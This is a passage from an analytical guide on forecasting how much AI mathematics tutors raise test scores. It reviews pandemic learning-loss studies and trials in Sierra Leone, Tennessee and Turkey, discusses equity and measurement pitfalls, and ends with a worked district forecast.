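Records from Zearn, an online mathematics program, show differences in use more directly. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, tracked students' use of the program and grouped the students by the median household income in their school's ZIP code. According to LA School Report, students in low-income areas progressed through lessons 36 percent more slowly early in the closures than before, while students in high-income areas sped up. Zearn's chief executive, Shalinee Sharma, told the same outlet that participation and progress had been about equal across income levels in the previous four years.

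Students in low-income areas later made up part of the difference. By 11 October 2020, participation was 3.9 percent above its January level in high-income areas and 10.3 percent below it in low-income areas, Good Morning America reports. If both groups had started at 10 hours a year, these changes would put them at 10.4 and 9.0 hours. At the earlier estimate of 0.006 SD per hour, that difference amounts to less than 0.01 SD. A 36 percent drop in hours that lasted all year would mean a loss of about 0.02 SD.

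Unequal use of a program with small effects can't widen the achievement gap by much. Unequal use would matter more if the program taught more, so improving the tutor without addressing who uses it could widen the gap instead of closing it.

Opening schools did not completely solve the problem of unequal participation. Zearn's *With Omicron, another inequitable shock in math learning* describes a new gap in participation between low- and high-income schools during the Omicron wave, which seemed to follow infection rates rather than school closures. Even tutoring scheduled during the school day does not reach children who are at home sick.

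### Poorer countries

Betthäuser and colleagues found that the learning deficit was 0.29 SD larger in middle-income countries than in high-income ones, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.50 SD. The middle-income data come from one study in each of four countries, with deficits of 0.65 SD in South Africa, 0.54 in Mexico, 0.31 in Brazil and 0.12 in Colombia. Colombia's deficit equals the median estimate for high-income countries.

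The interval is probably too narrow, because it is hard to know how much countries vary from a sample of four. For a rough check, treat the four deficits as four separate observations. Their average is about 0.40 SD, and their standard deviation is 0.24, which gives a standard error of

0.24 / √4 = 0.12 SD.

With so few observations, a 95 percent interval extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 0.03 to 0.78 SD. That range includes the high-income median of 0.12 SD. Deficits were probably larger in middle-income countries, but how much larger is quite uncertain.

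It would also be a mistake to subtract 0.29 SD from a forecast for AI tutors in these countries. Their schools generally stayed closed for longer and had less equipment for remote teaching, but neither fact implies that children there would learn less from an hour with a good tutor in an open school.

They might well learn more, relative to usual practice, because a tutor adds more when the lesson it replaces would have taught little.

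Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice software has had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching, as in one experiment in India. The gain of almost half an SD from supervised Khan Academy practice in Uttar Pradesh fits this pattern. According to *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, supervision raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week over 31 weeks, or about 21 extra hours. If the extra practice caused the whole gain, each extra hour raised scores by about 0.02 SD, more than four times the estimate for American classes using Khan Academy without AI. The supervisors may also have helped in other ways, and the tests differed, so weaker usual teaching may explain only part of the difference.

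### Prior attainment in the Sierra Leone trial

In the trial of Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone, students who already knew more mathematics gained more. Google estimates the effect as

effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × z,

where z is the student's score before the trial, in SD above or below the average. The 95 percent interval for the slope of 0.195 runs from 0.074 to 0.315, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

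Two students in the same school and grade, one starting 1 SD below average and the other 1 SD above, illustrate how this affects a gap. With usual lessons, they would finish much closer together, because each SD of difference on the first test predicted only 0.187 SD on the second. Any single test involves luck, so students with very low scores tend to do somewhat better next time. In the table, zero on the final test is the expected score of an average student who had usual lessons.

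| | Weaker student | Stronger student | Average of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the trial | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Final score with usual lessons | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Effect of Gemini lessons | +0.06 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| Final score with Gemini lessons | −0.13 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Both students gain, and the average rises by 0.25 SD, but the gap between them doubles. A minister would want to expand the program based on the average alone, but might cancel it based on the gap alone, even though cancelling it would leave both students worse off.

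The formula predicts no benefit for a student 1.28 SD below average (0.250/0.195), which is about the 10th percentile on a bell curve, and harm for students below that point. A straight line is least reliable at its ends, so this prediction is much less certain than the general pattern.

A program like this can also widen the gap between rich and poor, even if income itself doesn't affect how much a student gains. If children from richer families start 0.8 SD ahead, the slope would add 0.8 × 0.195, or about 0.16 SD, to their lead. A subgroup analysis by income alone might show that richer children gained more, but not why.

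Part of the slope could come from something about grade 8 other than prior attainment, such as the topics or the teachers. Google found that grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Both grades took the same test, so the eighth graders probably started with higher scores. Google analysed grade and prior attainment separately, so its results don't show how much of the slope comes from each.

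Google suspects that low motivation and poor digital and reading skills held weaker students back. Reading is the least convincing explanation, because students' reading scores before the trial made no detectable difference to their gains in mathematics. The lesson format may also have contributed. Teachers wrote the opening prompts for the whole class, so the prompts may have been too hard for the weakest students, and the stronger student in each pair may have done more of the thinking. Google could not link conversations to individual students' test scores, so it cannot check these explanations directly.

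### Subgroups in the American trials

Oreopoulos and Low looked for differences by race, gender, special education, grade, starting score and eligibility for free or reduced-price meals. They detected none, but the trial could have detected only large ones. Students who qualified for subsidised meals gained 0.005 SD more per term than other students, with a standard error of 0.020, so the true difference could be about 0.04 SD in either direction. The average effect was only 0.04 SD per term, so poorer students may have gained twice as much as the others or almost nothing.

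The result for prior attainment is even less precise. The effect rose by 0.013 SD for each SD of starting score, with a standard error of 0.040. In Sierra Leone, the slope was 78 percent as large as the average effect. A slope of the same proportion to the average effect in Tennessee would be 0.031 SD, well within the margin of error. The trial covered only students who had entered remedial mathematics, so it provides no evidence about students who started well ahead.

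The Tennessee result therefore doesn't prove that AI tutors help everyone equally, nor does it contradict the Sierra Leone result.

The clearest American evidence is about which children use an AI tutor. Robinson and colleagues assigned some children to work alone with an AI reading tutor, and found that those who used it were higher achieving and less likely to receive special education than those who never did. More than 80 percent of the children in these trials were economically disadvantaged, so family income probably doesn't explain much of this difference. Teachers may have had good reasons to give some children other help instead. But the districts had expected every child to use the tutor, and the children who most needed reading practice were the least likely to get it from the tutor.

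Weaker students may also learn less in the time they spend, as they did in the study of Khan Academy practice without AI. Stronger students in that study practised more and completed more skills.

Differences in use and in learning per hour multiply. If an average student uses a tutor for 10 hours and gains 0.006 SD per hour, the total is 0.06 SD. A weaker student who uses it half as much and learns three quarters as much per hour gains

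5 × 0.0045 = 0.023 SD,

which is less than 40 percent of the average student's gain. These proportions are invented, but they show how two fairly ordinary differences can produce a large one.

### Evidence that weaker students can gain more

Practice software can help students with lower prior scores more than those with higher ones, as it did in the Maine trial of ASSISTments, an online homework program. Stronger students may have less to gain from immediate feedback because they make fewer mistakes and can often find them without help.

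*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students benefit more than higher-performing students when human tutors work alongside the software. A human tutor can approach a student who is stuck but hasn't asked for help, which may matter most for students who rarely ask.

In Uttar Pradesh, where supervisors made sure students practised, gains were spread broadly across achievement levels. This suggests that optional use causes some of the inequality. It can't be the only cause, because Sierra Leone's students also worked in scheduled, supervised lessons and the stronger ones still gained more. A forecaster should check that the product gives weaker students work they can do and that the school makes sure they do it.

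### Changing the estimates

Family income needs no separate adjustment if students use the tutor in scheduled lessons that would otherwise be remedial practice, because no trial has shown that income changes the gain per hour. For optional use at home, it is reasonable to forecast about 15 percent fewer hours for students from low-income areas, in line with the difference in Zearn participation in October 2020, and to allow for up to 40 percent fewer. The larger estimated loss among first-generation students at Maryland is another reason for caution when use is optional.

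Replacing good lessons with AI tutoring could harm poorer students more than unequal use of the tutor does. In the earlier pessimistic case, where a tutor no better than remote lessons replaces one mathematics lesson in five, the estimates from 2020–21 imply a loss of about 0.07 SD in a high-poverty school and 0.04 SD in a low-poverty one.

The evidence supports a modest adjustment for prior attainment. If gains rose with prior attainment in the same proportion as in Sierra Leone, a program that raises the average by 0.06 SD would add about 0.05 SD more for each additional SD of prior attainment. The evidence from Maine and Uttar Pradesh makes a smaller difference more likely, so 0.02 SD is a sensible central estimate, with a range from −0.02 to 0.05. A student who starts 1 SD below average would then gain about 0.04 SD, and one who starts 1 SD above would gain about 0.08 SD. The Tennessee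 students started about two thirds of an SD below their schools' average, so a similar trial covering whole grades might find an effect about 0.01 SD larger.

For supervised use in school in a low- or middle-income country, a reasonable estimate of the gain is 0.012 SD per hour, with a wide range from zero to about 0.022. The estimate is twice the figure for a rich country, but below the results from Sierra Leone and Uttar Pradesh because those programs had unusually strong support. Hours of use need a separate estimate, since a ministry would have to provide the devices, electricity and staff that the Sierra Leone trial supplied.

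All three specimen questions concern high-income countries, where the lessons that a tutor replaces probably teach more than those in Sierra Leone. If teachers in high-income countries build whole lessons around an AI tutor, the earlier estimate of 0.009 SD per hour should come down to about 0.007.

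## Checking what was measured, on whom and against what

Every estimate so far comes from test scores, and more results will appear before the specimen questions resolve. When a company announces that its tutor raised scores by 0.3 SD, a forecaster needs to know what the test covered, which students took it and what the comparison students were doing. Studies from the pandemic are good practice for this. Schools suspended many of their usual tests in 2020, so researchers used whatever scores they could find, and some of those scores supported opposite conclusions.

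### Scores from inside the software

Snappet is adaptive practice software that Dutch primary schools use for mathematics. Meeter (2021), in *Primary school mathematics during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 53,656 pupils who used it during the lockdown with similar pupils a year earlier, and found that the lockdown group progressed faster. The improvement was greater among weak pupils and in the lower grades, but smaller in schools with disadvantaged populations. Yet that same spring, Dutch primary pupils lost about 0.08 SD on the national tests that Engzell and colleagues studied.

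Germany had a similar contradiction. Spitzer and Moeller (2024), in *Performance increases in mathematics within an intelligent tutoring system*, followed 2,708 students who used a mathematics program called Bettermarks before, during and after the closures. Some problem sets are harder than others, so they scored each result against the usual one:

relative accuracy = student's accuracy − average accuracy of all users on that problem set

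Relative accuracy is a student's score on a set minus the average score on that set, so a student who gets 90 percent where the average is 80 percent scores +10 points. During the first closure, students' relative accuracy was about 4 points higher than in the same months of earlier years, and it was still about 2 points higher in spring 2021, after schools had reopened. Outside tests showed no such improvement. German fifth graders scored slightly lower in mathematics and reading in 2020 than in the three previous years, according to *Reading and math skills development among Finnish primary school children*.

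One explanation is that the software helped. In the Dutch data, pupils who increased their use more also tended to gain more, and the gains remained after the lockdown. Spitzer and Moeller also describe an earlier German study in which students improved when teachers assigned them single problem sets, but not when students chose their own work or teachers assigned a whole book of problems at once. Help from parents can't easily explain that difference, because parents could have helped in all three cases.

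The national results don't rule out this explanation, because they include schools that never used the software. A pupil could also get better at the on-screen exercises while falling behind in everything else lessons normally cover.

But the software's records could also be misleading. They don't show whether a parent or an older sister worked out the answer. When students repeated a problem set, Spitzer and Moeller counted only the best attempt, which favours anyone with more time to try again. They also suggest that some teachers may have started counting the scores towards grades, which would have given students a new reason to be careful.

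The mix of students using a program may also have changed. Rutherford, Duck and colleagues used records from another mathematics program in place of suspended tests and found that students engaged less with it during the pandemic, while those who did engage scored higher. In a class where 20 strong pupils average 80 percent and 10 weaker ones average 50 percent, the overall average is 70 percent. If five of the weaker pupils stop logging on, the average rises to 74 percent even though nobody has learned anything.

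Spitzer and Moeller avoided this error by following the same students throughout. However, they included only students who completed at least five problem sets in every period. This excluded students who stopped working in March 2020, who probably lost the most.

Swiss data suggest that the type of score matters more than whether it comes from software. BOLD's *Learning gains and equity during COVID-19 school closures* explains that the program studied by Tomasik and colleagues offers both practice and adaptive tests scored on a common scale. Primary pupils' progress on that scale fell sharply during the closures. Accuracy on assigned exercises is a different measure, and it can rise because the exercises, the pupils' effort or the help they get has changed.

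The extra practice probably did some good, but these studies can't show how much because neither had a comparison group without the software. Comparing the national test results of schools with and without Snappet, before and after the lockdown, would have given a much better estimate. Until someone makes a comparison like that, a forecaster should treat rising scores inside a product as evidence that students are using it and getting better at its exercises, and should leave them out of the estimate of g.

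### Help that disappears before the exam

AI tutors add another difficulty because they can do the student's work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured the consequences in a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of one semester's mathematics curriculum in grades 9 to 11.

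In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students practised, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Only the practice differed between classes. Some students had their notes and textbook but no devices. Others had a chat window with GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a restricted version. Its instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and told GPT-4 to give hints without revealing the answer.

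An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results. These are average scores after adjusting for students' previous grades:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 limited to hints | 65% | 32% |

Unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 0.48 SD and lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, where the SD is the standard deviation of scores in the comparison classes. In the formula for lasting effect, w would be about −0.4. The restricted version raised practice scores by 1.26 SD and left exam scores almost unchanged, so its w is close to zero. Both versions would have seemed extremely effective to anyone who saw only the practice scores.

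Students most often asked the unrestricted version, "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues put that question to it ten times for each problem, and it was right only 51 percent of the time, so they checked whether its mistakes had misled students. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, practice scores were much lower, but scores on the matching exam problems were not detectably worse. There was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did harm. The researchers conclude that students did worse mainly because they had used GPT-4 as a crutch. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, which would raise practice scores further without giving students any more reason to think.

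Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the restricted version thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A survey in which students say a tutor helped them is therefore poor evidence that it did.

This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Students took the exam straight after the practice, so it doesn't show what a year of use would do. The 95 percent range for the restricted version runs from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, so the true effect could be a gain as large as the one in Tennessee. Open access doesn't always harm learning, since the university students in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues learned more with it. But the gap between practice and exam scores is so wide that a forecaster should ignore any score that students earned while they could still use the AI.

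### Results for the keenest users

The 0.26 SD that Holt quotes for regular users of Khan Academy comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, by Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill. All three worked for Khan Academy. They studied 181,359 students in grades 3 to 8 during 2020–21 and grouped them by weekly practice time. About 41 percent had never used the program, 45 percent had used it for less than 15 minutes a week, 9 percent for 15 to 29 minutes, and 5 percent for the recommended 30 minutes or more.

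Students and teachers decided who practised for 30 minutes, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards, so the 0.26 SD is not an effect of assignment. If conscientious students practise more and also learn more from ordinary lessons, heavy users will score higher even if the program teaches nothing. A randomized trial has the same problem if its researchers compare only the heavy users with the whole comparison group.

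Grimaldi and colleagues found evidence of this in their own data. Students who practised more mathematics on Khan Academy also improved more in reading, which the program doesn't teach. They therefore subtracted the difference in reading from the difference in mathematics:

effect = (M₃₀ − M₁₅) − (R₃₀ − R₁₅)

M₃₀ and R₃₀ are the growth in mathematics and reading of students who practised at least 30 minutes a week. M₁₅ and R₁₅ are the growth in the same subjects of students who practised less than 15 minutes a week. The result was 0.26 SD, and the same method gave 0.15 SD for students who practised 15 to 29 minutes.

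The subtraction removes the influence of anything that helps both subjects equally, such as a supportive parent, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove the influence of something that helps only mathematics. About 57 percent of the variation in practice time was between teachers, schools and districts, so heavy use often reflects a teacher who set aside time for it. In middle school, that teacher may teach mathematics but not reading. If such teachers are also better at teaching mathematics in general, the estimated effect of Khan Academy includes the effect of their skill.

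The comparison also leaves out the 41 percent of students who never used the program. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, since they already differed from the other students before the year began and some may have lacked a computer or an internet connection. But a district that buys the program has to count these students when it judges the results.

The unit is unusual as well. Grimaldi and colleagues measured each student's growth against the spread of growth among students with the same starting score, and that spread is narrower than the spread of scores in a whole grade. If r is the correlation between autumn and spring scores, then roughly

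SD of growth = SD of scores × √(1 − r²).

If r is 0.8, an assumed but realistic value, the square root is 0.6, and 0.26 SD of growth is only about 0.16 SD in the usual unit. The earlier estimate of the average effect across all students would then fall from 0.012 SD to about 0.007 SD.

Even the smaller figure looks too high. If the two tests were 30 weeks apart, heavy users practised for at least 15 hours, while the typical student in the lowest group of users practised for 1.7 hours. A difference of 0.16 SD over about 13 extra hours is 0.012 SD per hour. Eames and colleagues, who guarded better against selection in their later study of Khan Academy practice, found 0.0047 SD per hour. Heavy users may have practised for much more than 15 hours, which would narrow the gap between the two estimates, but selection probably explains some of it.

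Selection usually makes a product look better than it is, but it can make the product look worse when teachers give the most practice to struggling students.

### Pupils who missed the test

Several of the pandemic studies tested too few disadvantaged pupils in the later round. According to Betthäuser and colleagues, the researchers didn't always adjust for this, and some reported nothing about missing pupils.

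Suppose a fifth of pupils are disadvantaged and score 0.5 SD below the rest. If half of the disadvantaged pupils miss the second test, the average score of those who remain rises by about 0.04 SD. The study would then measure a true deficit of 0.14 SD as 0.10 SD, understating it by almost a third.

Following the same children prevents a change in who takes the tests from being mistaken for a change in learning. Weidmann, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Disruptions*, used five rounds of reading and mathematics tests but included only pupils who had also taken a test in 2019, before the pandemic. Even this design underestimates the deficit if the children who drop out of the data lost the most. Researchers can look for signs of that by comparing the earlier scores of pupils who took the later test with those of pupils who missed it, as Kozakowski and colleagues did in Pittsburgh.

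A trial of an AI tutor can mislead if more students miss the final test in one group than in the other. If scores follow a bell curve and the weakest tenth of the tutored students skip the test, the average of those who remain is 0.195 SD higher than the full group's would have been, even if the tutoring taught them nothing. That is about three times the effect in Tennessee. Real absences are never so concentrated among the weakest students, but even a much milder version could distort a reported effect of 0.06 SD. A forecaster should check what share of each group took the final test and be wary if the shares differ by more than a few percentage points.

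### Tests taken at home

Some early pandemic scores came from tests that children took at home without school supervision. If one pupil in ten received help that raised their score by 0.5 SD, the average would rise by 0.05 SD, enough to hide more than a third of a 0.14 SD deficit.

Progress may have become so uneven among Swiss primary pupils during the closures partly because some parents corrected their children's answers. Other children may really have learned more at home, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two groups. If parents did help, the pupils lost more than the published figures suggest.

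The error reverses when the first test is taken at home. A child who gets help on the autumn test but not the spring one seems to have learned less than they did. Grimaldi and colleagues note that nearly two thirds of American students were in some form of distance learning in autumn 2020, so their study probably includes many children who took the first test at home and the second in a classroom. Whether this raised or lowered the estimate for Khan Academy depends on which children got help.

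A student at home in 2026 can get help from a chatbot as easily as from a parent. A final test at home for an AI tutoring program would combine this problem with the one in the Turkish experiment, because after a term with the tutor, students know how to ask it for answers. A forecaster should give much more weight to tests taken in a supervised room, under the same conditions before and after the program.

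### Who wrote the test and who ran the study

Effects tend to be larger on tests that closely match what a program taught, as in the tutoring review that von Hippel cites. If a tutor spends a month on fractions, a fractions test is the right way to find out whether students learned them. But it would be a mistake to use the result to predict scores on a state test that covers the whole year.

Even the size of an SD depends on the test. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examined 197 studies of education programs in low- and middle-income countries, concentrating on reading. On tests that researchers had designed themselves, one more correct answer was worth from 0.08 to 0.80 SD. A gain of 0.3 SD could therefore mean nearly four more correct answers or less than half of one.

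If a test is so hard that most of the comparison group scores zero, the scores are bunched together, and a tiny improvement equals a large fraction of an SD. Rossiter and colleagues recommend that researchers report the raw gain, such as the number of extra questions answered correctly, alongside the effect in SDs, but only 23 percent of the papers they examined reported both.

Measured effects also vary with test format and trial size. Evans and Yuan (2020), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, found that effects in low- and middle-income countries were twice as large on multiple-choice tests as on tests with open-ended questions. The median effect on learning was 0.23 SD in randomized trials with at most 732 students and 0.06 SD in those with more than 4,974. Small trials may show larger effects because pilots are easier to run well, or because small trials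 with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

People often ask whether a study is independent as if the answer had to be yes or no. The researchers may be independent of the company when the test isn't, and the other way round:

| Study | Source of the scores | Who analysed them |
|---|---|---|
| Snappet during the Dutch lockdown | Exercises in Snappet | A university researcher |
| Heavy users of Khan Academy | NWEA, an outside testing organisation | Khan Academy staff |
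| Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone | Oxford MeasurEd, under contract to Google | Google and Fab AI |
| GPT-4 in Turkey | The school's teachers, with outside graders | University researchers who had built both tutors |

Snappet had no influence over Meeter's report, but the scores came from Snappet. The Khan Academy study used a sound test, but the company's own staff decided which students to compare. It matters that both the test and the analysis are independent of the company, as they were in the Tennessee trial.

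Readers can judge a company's result better by asking what the company could still have changed after seeing the data than by deducting a fixed amount from every company's result. In Sierra Leone, Google had already registered its analysis plan and handed the tests to a contractor, so it had little room to pick a flattering outcome. It could still have chosen not to publish, but readers can check whether it publishes all the other trials it has announced.

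Neither AI version raised scores on the Turkish exam, even though each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem. The similarity gave students every chance to show what they had learned from practising, which makes the lack of a gain more persuasive.

### What the comparison group was using

In the Turkish trial, the comparison students had no devices. That was realistic for a school lesson in 2023, but by December 2025 a majority of the American students in RAND's survey were using AI for homework. The comparison group in a trial that starts now will include many people who already use chatbots, and some who use good AI tutors.

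If some comparison students find an equally good tutor for themselves, the trial measures only the difference in use:

measured effect = e × (u − c)

Here e is the effect of using the tutor, u is the share of assigned students who use it, and c is the share of comparison students who use something just as good. If e is 0.10 SD, u is 80 percent and c is 30 percent, the measured effect is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.05 SD. That is what the school gained by providing the tutor, but it understates how much students learn from using it.

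When comparison students use chatbots badly, the tutor's measured effect rises instead. Suppose half of them lose 0.10 SD by letting an unrestricted chatbot do their homework, which lowers the comparison group's average by 0.05 SD. A tutor that teaches nothing, but that students use instead of the chatbot, would then appear to raise scores by 0.05 SD, the threshold in Questions 1 and 2. The district would still benefit, though banning the chatbot might achieve the same gain for less money. In practice, students may well use the tutor at school and the chatbot at home, in which case most of this gain would disappear.

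It is therefore hard to predict which way an ordinary comparison group in 2026 will bias a result. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by recording what both groups use, including at home. Without that information, a forecaster shouldn't treat trials from 2019, 2023 and 2026 as measurements of the same thing, even when the stated comparison in all three is usual practice.

### Turning standard deviations into years

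Few people know how much learning 0.258 standard deviations represents, so Google also described its result in Sierra Leone as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. Students had used Gemini for only about 15 hours over nine weeks, which is a good reason to check how standard deviations were converted to years.

The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years matches the figures in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which compared the reading test scores of adults with different amounts of schooling in five low- and middle-income countries. Each additional year of schooling was associated with a score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. Dividing 0.258 by 0.21 gives 1.2 years, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 1.7.

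Google's trial tested teenagers in mathematics rather than adults in reading. The two SDs also measure different spreads, because reading ability varies far more among adults with zero to twelve years of schooling than mathematics ability does among pupils in two neighbouring grades.

Suppose, for example, that a year of school adds 10 points on a test, and that the SD of scores is 60 points among adults and 40 among pupils. A year of school then equals 10/60, or 0.17 SD, among adults. A program that raises pupils' scores by 0.258 SD adds 0.258 × 40, or about 10 points, which is one year's learning. Dividing 0.258 by the adult figure of 0.17 would give a year and a half instead.

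Betthäuser and colleagues use a different yardstick for the pandemic. They take students' normal progress to be about 0.4 SD per school year, which makes the average deficit of 0.14 SD equal to 35 percent of a year. The Dutch tests roughly agree with this, since pupils there normally gain 0.08 SD in eight to ten weeks, or 0.32 to 0.40 SD over 40 weeks. Running both results through both yardsticks gives the following:

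| Result | At 0.4 SD per year | At 0.15 to 0.21 SD per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from Gemini lessons, 0.258 SD | 0.65 years | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Average pandemic deficit, 0.14 SD | 0.35 years | 0.7 to 0.9 years |

Using the same yardstick for both, nine weeks of Gemini lessons produced 1.8 times as much learning as was lost in the pandemic. Taking each figure as published would put the ratio between three and five. Even the 1.8 is only loosely meaningful, because the tests and the students were so different.

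The lower figure of 0.65 years isn't necessarily right for Sierra Leone either. If pupils there normally gain less in a year than the estimated 0.4 SD, a gain of 0.258 SD is more than 0.65 of a local school year. Age matters too, since the Swiss secondary pupils progressed much more slowly than the primary pupils even when schools were open. The best comparison would be with what similar Sierra Leonean pupils normally gain in a year on the same test.

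Converting an effect size into years of learning also tends to drop the margin of error. If a year of learning is 0.4 SD, the 95 percent interval for the Gemini lessons runs from about 0.07 to 1.2 years. If a year is 0.15 to 0.21 SD, the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.3 years. Rossiter and colleagues warn more generally that each additional conversion moves a result further from what children can do.

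Comparing an effect with those of other programs doesn't require a yearly rate. The Center for Global Development summarises Matthew Kraft's cut-offs for randomized trials in high-income countries, where an effect below 0.05 SD is small and one above 0.20 SD is large. By that standard, the Tennessee result of 0.062 SD is just inside the middle category. The Sierra Leone result of 0.258 SD is better compared with the mathematics results that Evans and Yuan collected from poorer countries, where it falls between the 80th and 90th percentiles. That is a very good result, but describing it as a year and a half of school makes it sound much more extraordinary.

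### A checklist for new results

- Did the scores come from an independent test, or from exercises inside the product? Leave the product's own scores out of the estimate of g.
- Did students take the test under supervision and without AI, in the same conditions before and after?
- Does the result cover everyone assigned to the program? If it covers only heavy users, look for the average across all students with access.
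- What share of each group took the final test, and did the missing students have lower earlier scores?
- How closely does the test match what the program taught, and how many more questions did students answer correctly?
- What could the product's maker still have changed after seeing the data?
- Which software and AI did the comparison students use, at school and at home?
- Whose scores does the SD describe? If the result is in years or months of learning, find the original figure in SD and use that.

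## Putting the estimates together in a worked forecast

Imagine a district that gives every student in grades 6 to 8 an AI mathematics tutor for one school year. The tutor comes with practice exercises, and students use it in three 30-minute sessions a week. The sessions take place in a support period that the schools already have, so no one misses an ordinary mathematics lesson. At the end of the year every student takes an independent test, including those who never logged on. The forecast is

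effect = h × g × s

As before, h is the hours of use and g is the gain per hour. The discount for scale, s, is the share of g that remains when a district runs the program without a research team, so an s of 1 means no loss. The formula assumes that every hour teaches about the same amount, which is reasonable for the first 20 hours or so, and that the tutor affects scores only through the hours students spend on it.

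### Hours of use and gain per hour

The table gives the effect before any discount. The lowest usage figure, 2.2 minutes a week, comes from children left alone with an AI reading tutor after school. The highest, 30 minutes, is the Tennessee average for weeks when sessions were running. The two rows between them use the earlier estimates for a program's first year and for an established program. The gains per hour come from the Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials.

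| Use over 36 weeks | Hours | Effect at 0.0072 SD per hour | Effect at 0.016 SD per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 minutes a week | 1.3 | 0.01 SD | 0.02 SD |
| First-year estimate | 5 | 0.04 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Established program | 10 | 0.07 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 30 minutes a week | 18 | 0.13 SD | 0.29 SD |

The forecast depends most on hours of use. Going from the top row to the bottom row multiplies the effect by almost 14, while switching to the higher gain per hour multiplies it by 2.2. A tutor that taught as much per hour as the Gemini lessons, but that students used for only 2.2 minutes a week, would have a smaller effect than the Tennessee package used for five hours a year.

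Once a forecaster knows that the district has scheduled the sessions, hours and gain per hour matter about equally, because each could plausibly be half or one and a half times its central estimate. For this district, the best estimates are 5 hours and 0.006 SD per hour, which multiply to 0.03 SD before the discount.

### How effects shrink as tutoring grows

Human tutoring is the best-documented case of a program that weakened as it grew. In the trials that Kraft and colleagues collected, programs for fewer than 100 students raised scores by an average of 0.55 SD. The average was 0.32 SD for programs with 100 to 399 students, 0.25 SD for 400 to 999, and 0.14 SD for 1,000 or more. The last figure is imprecise because only nine studies covered programs that large.

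Non-randomized evaluations of big public programs are even more discouraging. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of eight American districts that tutored more than 12,000 students in 2022–23. The average effects were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 SD in years 3 to 6 and had no effect in years 10 and 11. A statewide program in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect.

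Much of the shrinkage from small trials to large programs comes from lost hours, which the forecast above has already taken off, so cutting a small-trial estimate by a further two thirds or more would count those hours twice. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 2023–24 from a study that randomly assigned 17,330 students at eight American sites. Students who took part in tutoring gained 0.06 to 0.09 SD, far less than in the earlier trials that inspired the programs. Students in those trials had received between 2,030 and 4,940 minutes of tutoring a year, while the eight sites delivered only 631 to 2,287. Learning per minute was about the same. Program operators suggested that schools had too many other demands on their time to fit in more sessions.

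Nashville's results are harder to explain by lost hours. Its district program began with 132 students in spring 2021 and had reached more than 6,800 two years later. *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program* (Kraft, Edwards and Cannata, 2024) reports over 125,000 hours of tutoring, or about 18 hours per student. Average attendance rose from 16 to 24 sessions a semester as the program expanded. Reading scores improved by 0.04 to 0.09 SD, but math scores didn't improve.

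One likely reason is that comparison students spent the same period on adaptive practice software, which may have taught them nearly as much. Another is that tutoring helped students in the middle of the range but not those at the bottom. The What Works Clearinghouse (2026), the U.S. government's research review service, accepts the study's randomized results only with reservations, because many students dropped out of the data.

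Several causes of shrinkage either shouldn't affect an AI tutor or are already reflected in the estimate of g. Nashville ran out of volunteers and had to recruit its own teachers, but AI tutors don't have to be recruited. Most comparison sessions in Tennessee also used practice software, so the gain per hour there is already net of the software's effect. Oreopoulos and Low calculated that gain using the spread of scores across whole schools, so a narrow spread doesn't inflate it.

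A district could still lose the research team's support, and Oreopoulos and Low warn that other districts may not be able to reproduce it. Nobody has measured s for an AI tutor. The effect of Spain's online tutoring fell after Navarre took it over, which would make s about 0.4, while the eight American sites suggest a value close to 1. Part of Navarre's drop probably came from hiring different tutors, which can't happen with software, so 0.75 is a reasonable choice, with a range from 0.5 to 1.

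The forecast for the district's first year is therefore

5 × 0.006 × 0.75 = 0.0225 SD,

which would move the median student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. For an established program with 10 hours of use, it is 0.045 SD. Covering whole grades instead of only weaker students might add 0.005 SD in the first year, which is well within the uncertainty.

An effect this small could still be worth Tennessee's price of about $15 per student, compared with $1,200 to $2,000 for the tutoring that Bhatt and colleagues studied.

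### After the program ends

Gains from school programs often shrink after the program stops, partly because the other students eventually learn the same material. In the formula for lasting effect, p is the share of the gain that remains, and there is almost no evidence on its value for AI tutors. In Tennessee, students assigned to the tutor in the first year scored 0.005 SD higher the following autumn, with a standard error of 0.030. The first-year effect was 0.020 SD, so the autumn result is consistent with both complete fade-out and complete persistence.

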